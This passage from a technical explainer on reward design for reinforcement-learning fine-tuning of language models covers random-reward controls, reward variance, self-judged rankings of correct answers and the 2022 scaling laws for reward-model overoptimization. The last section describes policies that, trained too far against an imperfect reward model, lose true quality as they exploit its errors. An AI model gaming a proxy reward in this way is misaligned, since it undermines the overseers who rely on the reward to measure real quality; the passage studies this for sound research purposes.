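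Whatever the cause, a new reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points may work no better than a random one. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for its 2026 conference presentation recommends including spurious rewards as a control and testing several model families. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also ask for a comparison that takes less compute, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. These controls matter particularly for model-derived rewards, because much of the evidence for majority votes and self-certainty comes from Qwen models.

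### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward can pass the random-reward test and still teach very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the spread of the scores that the policy's own answers to a prompt receive:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* proves that when the reward varies little across the policy's responses to a prompt, the training objective is nearly flat, so each step barely changes the policy. This holds however accurate the reward is, so a perfectly accurate preference model can, in the same amount of training, produce a worse policy than a less accurate one whose rewards vary more.

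For example, two hypothetical graders score the same four answers, listed from best to worst. Grader A ranks all six pairs correctly, while grader B puts the second and third answers in the wrong order.

| Answer | A's score | Minus mean | Divided by standard deviation | B's score | Minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.52 | +0.015 | +1.34 | 0.90 | +0.35 | +1.18 |
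| Second | 0.51 | +0.005 | +0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.005 | −0.45 | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.51 |
| Worst | 0.49 | −0.015 | −1.34 | 0.10 | −0.45 | −1.52 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.35 from grader B and 0.015 from grader A, so the policy learns about 23 times faster from grader B, the less accurate grader. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the two advantages about equal, and the policy then benefits from grader A's better ranking.

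But division also magnifies noise. If both graders' repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.01, grader A puts two neighbouring answers in the wrong order 24% of the time. Grader B almost never does, because its scores are at least 0.2 apart.

When the algorithm doesn't divide, more training can't always make up for grader A's small differences, because the KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy is from the starting one. With $\beta=0.1$ and answers that start out equally likely, the optimal policy makes the best answer only 1.35 times as likely as the worst under grader A, compared with almost 3,000 times under grader B. Multiplying grader A's scores by 25 would fix this, but it would also multiply the noise.

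The variance of the rewards also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that the same preference model can give one language model's answers widely spread scores and another's nearly equal scores, so different policies need different preference models. They conclude that benchmarks which test a preference model without the policy are fundamentally limited. This may also help explain why a judge's accuracy has so often failed to predict the quality of the policy trained with it. Before training, a developer can measure the variance by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt, and can estimate the noise by scoring the same answers twice. The developer can also increase the variance by making the answers more different, as RLCD does with its contrasting prompts.

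For a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that receive a 1. The variance is 0.25 when half the answers receive a 1, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when all do.

### Four ways to rank correct answers

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, asked whether a model can still learn from problems it always solves. They took 2,302 problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved in all eight attempts. They then scored the eight correct solutions to each problem in four ways:

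- a random number
- the share of head-to-head comparisons the solution won, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the judge of its own work
- the same share with a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, as the judge
- one divided by the solution's average token entropy, so that confident solutions score highest.

They trained the model on these scores with two offline methods. DPO used the best and worst solution to each problem as a pair. The other method, σ-RRHF, imitates the top solution and adds a penalty when a lower-scoring solution is more likely than a higher-scoring one:

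$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{s_i<s_j}\sigma(s_j-s_i)\,\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is a solution's score and $p_i$ is its average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set, where the original model scored 67.8% and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions reached 68.1%.

| Score used for ranking | DPO | σ-RRHF |
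|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Self-judge | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Strong judge | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Inverse entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |

With DPO, pairs ranked at random left accuracy unchanged, so the 7.7-point gain from the strong judge must come from its ranking. With σ-RRHF, random scores lowered accuracy by about three points and the model's own judgements lowered it by more than twelve, so the self-judge was worse than scores that carry no information.

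The self-judge's rankings explain the damage. Their correlation with the strong judge's rankings averaged −0.20 across problems and was positive on only 28% of them. Random scores largely cancel out over many problems, but the self-judge's errors were mostly in the same direction. The damage was greater with σ-RRHF because it fits the full ranking of all eight solutions and has no KL penalty. With DPO, the model barely learned the self-judged preferences, since the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected solutions stayed near zero.

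The same judge did better on long sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, where its correlation with the strong judge was 0.15. Training with σ-RRHF on sums that the model already solved raised accuracy on a test of mostly harder sums from 10.6% to 21.2% with self-judged scores and to 29.3% with inverse entropy. Supervised fine-tuning reached 19.4%. The researchers didn't try random scores in this experiment, so the self-judge's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of imitating correct solutions. They did test random selection with DPO on hard sums, where each pair contained one right and one wrong solution. Accuracy was 29.6% with randomly chosen pairs and 34.9% with pairs chosen by the self-judge.

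Inverse entropy was also unreliable. It correlated with the strong judge's ranking at 0.56 on GSM8K and helped the base model, but it lowered the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1%. Instruction tuning had probably already made that model's answers low in entropy, so lowering it further had little benefit. These results all come from one small model in two versions, and the researchers reported the best of several settings for each method. Measuring a judge's correlation with a stronger one takes little compute, and a panel of independent judges can repeat this check during training.

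The strength of the KL penalty also had a large effect on accuracy. When Hiss and colleagues trained the model with DPO on self-judged solutions to easy sums, the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 cut accuracy on the harder test from 10.6% to 5.1%. With $\beta=5$, which keeps the policy much closer to the original, accuracy rose to 13.6%.

### Training distance and true quality

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a policy can move before an imperfect reward stops helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated a large preference model as the true standard, called the gold model, and used its labels to train smaller preference models. They then trained policies against the small models and scored the answers with the gold one. They defined the distance as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

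$$d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the gain in the gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Roughly, $a$ describes how useful the reward is at first, and $b$ describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. When a system samples many answers and keeps the top-scoring one instead of training, the curve is $d\,(a-b\,d)$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives the following gains.

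| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The second distance is always about 2.7 times the first, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A more accurate reward, with a smaller $b$, has a higher peak at a larger $d$. Locating the peak with this formula requires gold scores to fit $a$ and $b$.

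The newer experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues have a similar design, with language models as judges, but with scores tracked by training step rather than by distance. Steps are harder to compare between experiments because a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty moves the policy further per step.

The 2022 formula also assumes that the reward stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a majority vote, which changes with the policy.
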